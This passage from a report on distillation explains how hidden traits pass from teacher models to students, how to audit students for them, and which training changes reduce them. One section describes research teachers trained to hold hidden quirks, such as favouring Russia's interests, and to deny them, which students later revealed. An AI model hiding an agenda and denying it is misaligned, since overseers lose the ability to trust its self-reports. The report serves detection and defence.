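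The method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. All the experiments used one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with small LoRA updates, and the teacher had the same system prompt for every task. A persona project would need varied tasks as well. If every dataset asked for a choice between two replies, the skill of choosing would be as constant across them as any bias, so STIFLE could not separate the two.

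The newest method needs only one student with a trait. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) introduced a "weight lens", which measures how strongly a student's LoRA update points towards the base model's internal representation of each of 12,688 English words. The teacher's favourite animal or colour ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. For every student whose teacher favoured cats, "kitten" ranked above "cat". Some word always ranks first, even for a student without a trait, so Amjith and colleagues compared the scores with those of ten students trained by neutral teachers. The scores separated the two groups almost perfectly.

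The same experiments show why a team that has found a topic should test for both liking and disliking. Students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a teacher that loved cats and 8% for the original model. The lens has worked on simple concepts, mostly in one model. A rule such as "older people find long texts tiring" is harder to express as a word or short phrase, so a clean result would be weak evidence that the student hasn't learned it.

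### Asking a student about its teacher

A fault may also go unlisted because the teacher denies it. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) treats trait transfer as a way to investigate the teacher. If a trait passes to the student more readily than the habit of denying it, questioning the student can reveal a trait that the teacher denies.

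Prasanna and colleagues used 14 Llama models with 70 billion parameters as teachers. Earlier researchers had trained each one to have a hidden quirk, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then to deny it. Prasanna and colleagues trained the original Llama model, which had no quirk, on each teacher's answers to ordinary chat questions. They then asked the teachers and the resulting students questions such as what made them different from other assistants, under three system prompts that encouraged disclosure to different degrees. The teachers described their quirks in 4%, 7% and 22% of answers, and the students in 16%, 40% and 65%.

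The student figures are the highest among many saved versions, which favours the students, although the result held up under other choices. Students of a teacher without a quirk are a useful control. With the most direct prompt, their answers matched 12 of the 14 quirks at most 1.5% of the time, but matched the other two, self-promotion and seeking an emotional bond, 16.5% of the time, so those two need a higher threshold. In another test, a model that didn't know the quirks read three answers at a time and identified at least the quirk's topic in 78% of attempts with the students' answers and 38% with the teachers'.

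The students' descriptions of the quirks don't seem to come from visible examples in the data. Removing every example that displayed a quirk made no significant difference. One teacher became peppier over the course of a long conversation. Single answers can't show this habit, but the teacher's student still described it in more than 80% of answers to the direct prompt.

Two failures limit the method. An 8-billion-parameter Llama student trained on the same data described the quirks in only 18% of answers, fewer than the teachers did. When the teachers had been trained to deny their quirks with a different training method, KTO, the rate rose only from 0.3% to 7%. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that these teachers had little internal knowledge of their quirks to pass on. A persona project should therefore train a copy of the teacher's starting model on the teacher's answers and question that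 copy, rather than the small final student. This requires open weights and the budget to fine-tune a large model. The experiments also did not include reasoning models, which are the usual teachers for traces.

### Choosing a remedy

Filtering the text is the easiest remedy and works on faults that a reader or program can detect, such as explicit remarks about age. It does little against hidden traits. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teacher models with a favourite animal paraphrased sentences about other subjects, and a second model rejected unfaithful paraphrases. Preferences for dolphins and eagles still passed to the students, even through paraphrases of sentences that contradicted them.

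Prasanna and colleagues compared stronger ways of changing the data. They trained a Llama student on mathematics from a Qwen teacher with a favourite animal, after filters had removed every visible reference to the animal.

| Change to the training data | Student names the animal | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 77% |
| Questions paraphrased | 22% | 78% |
| Answers paraphrased piece by piece | 11% | 73% |
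| Answers paraphrased in one go | 5% | 53% |
| 1,000 examples repeated 16 times, not 16,000 used once | 2% | About the same |

Repeating a small dataset takes no extra resources and doesn't require knowing what the trait is. Nobody knows why it works, though the student may be memorising the wording of the examples instead of learning the pattern behind them. In persona work, 1,000 examples would cover far fewer users and situations than a larger dataset, which could make individual predictions worse.

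Using a teacher from another model family is also an easy precaution if a good one is available. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma students on number lists from each family. Students named the owl in 7 to 29% of answers when teacher and student were the same model, and in at most about 2% when the families differed. But number lists are an easy case. The 34% in the table above comes from a Qwen teacher and a Llama student, and other traits have also crossed families through ordinary text. Changing the family lowers the risk, but the student still needs an audit.

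Pooling traces from several teachers can reduce a bias without removing it. If one of three teachers predicts the shorter reply for 80% of older users and the other two for 60%, pooling equal numbers of their traces gives about 67%. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) criticises averaging for this reason and instead trains separate models on independent datasets, then checks whether they agree at each step of generation. This should help if only a minority of the datasets carry the bias, but running several models for each prediction uses much of the compute that distillation was meant to save.

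Two other remedies change the training itself. Liu and colleagues limit the student's movement along one known trait. Before training, they collect test questions with biased and neutral answers and work out how a biased system prompt changes the model's probabilities for them. During training, they measure the student's drift d in that direction every five steps and add a penalty when it leaves a narrow corridor of half-width h:

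penalty = λ × [max(0, d − h)² + max(0, −h − d)²]

With h = 0.1, a drift of 0.05 has no penalty and a drift of 0.3 has a penalty of 0.04λ, where λ sets the penalty's strength. In Qwen students, the penalty cut malicious responses from 29.5% to 6.4% and the preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7%, close to the original model's 1.1%. Their accuracy on the training task barely fell, but Llama students lost about 4 points in the animal experiments. Results without the penalty varied widely between seeds (the standard deviation for owls was 15.7 points), so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The main limitation is that the team has to know the trait and write test questions for it.

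For unknown traits, Yanagisawa and colleagues suggest penalising the KL divergence from the original model throughout the first pass over the data, then reducing the penalty steadily to zero. On mathematical reasoning traces, this cut the average rise in the probability of the teacher's favourite animal from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points. The average gain in mathematics accuracy fell only from 23.0 to 22.2 points, although one Llama student lost 7.3 points. The method worked more consistently than paraphrasing the prompts or freezing some of the model's layers. A penalty that grew towards the end of training worked less well, probably because the student had already picked up the trait. The method needs an extra pass through the original model at each step, and Yanagisawa and colleagues did not test it on harmful traits.

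Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty reduced accuracy much more, by about 12 points when it matched their corridor on malicious responses. The tasks and traits differed, so the two results don't show which method is better in general.

A sensible order for most projects is to filter out visible faults, then choose a teacher from another family if its traces are equally good, and then run the audit. If the audit finds a fault the team can describe, the corridor has the best evidence. If it finds only an unexplained shift, the early KL penalty is a better choice. Either way, the team has to repeat the audit on the new student.

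### A record for each student

Someone may discover a fault in the teacher months later and need to know which students it affects. Outsiders may also be able to identify the teacher from the student's writing. A short record covers both cases. It should give the share of traces rejected, both overall and for each group of users, because a filter that discards more traces about one group leaves the student with less to learn about that group. The entries below are invented.

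| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Teacher and version | Open model with 120 billion parameters, downloaded 3 November 2026, licence saved |
| Prompts and personas | Full teacher prompt saved; personas written from each user's last 15 choices; student sees the same persona |
| Filters | At least 13 of 16 traces match the real choice; traces that give age as a reason removed |
| Rejected share | 58% of traces overall, 71% for users over 65 |
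| Tests run | Age stereotype: 10%, control 5%, 430 prompts, six seeds each; repeated without personas and on questions about money |
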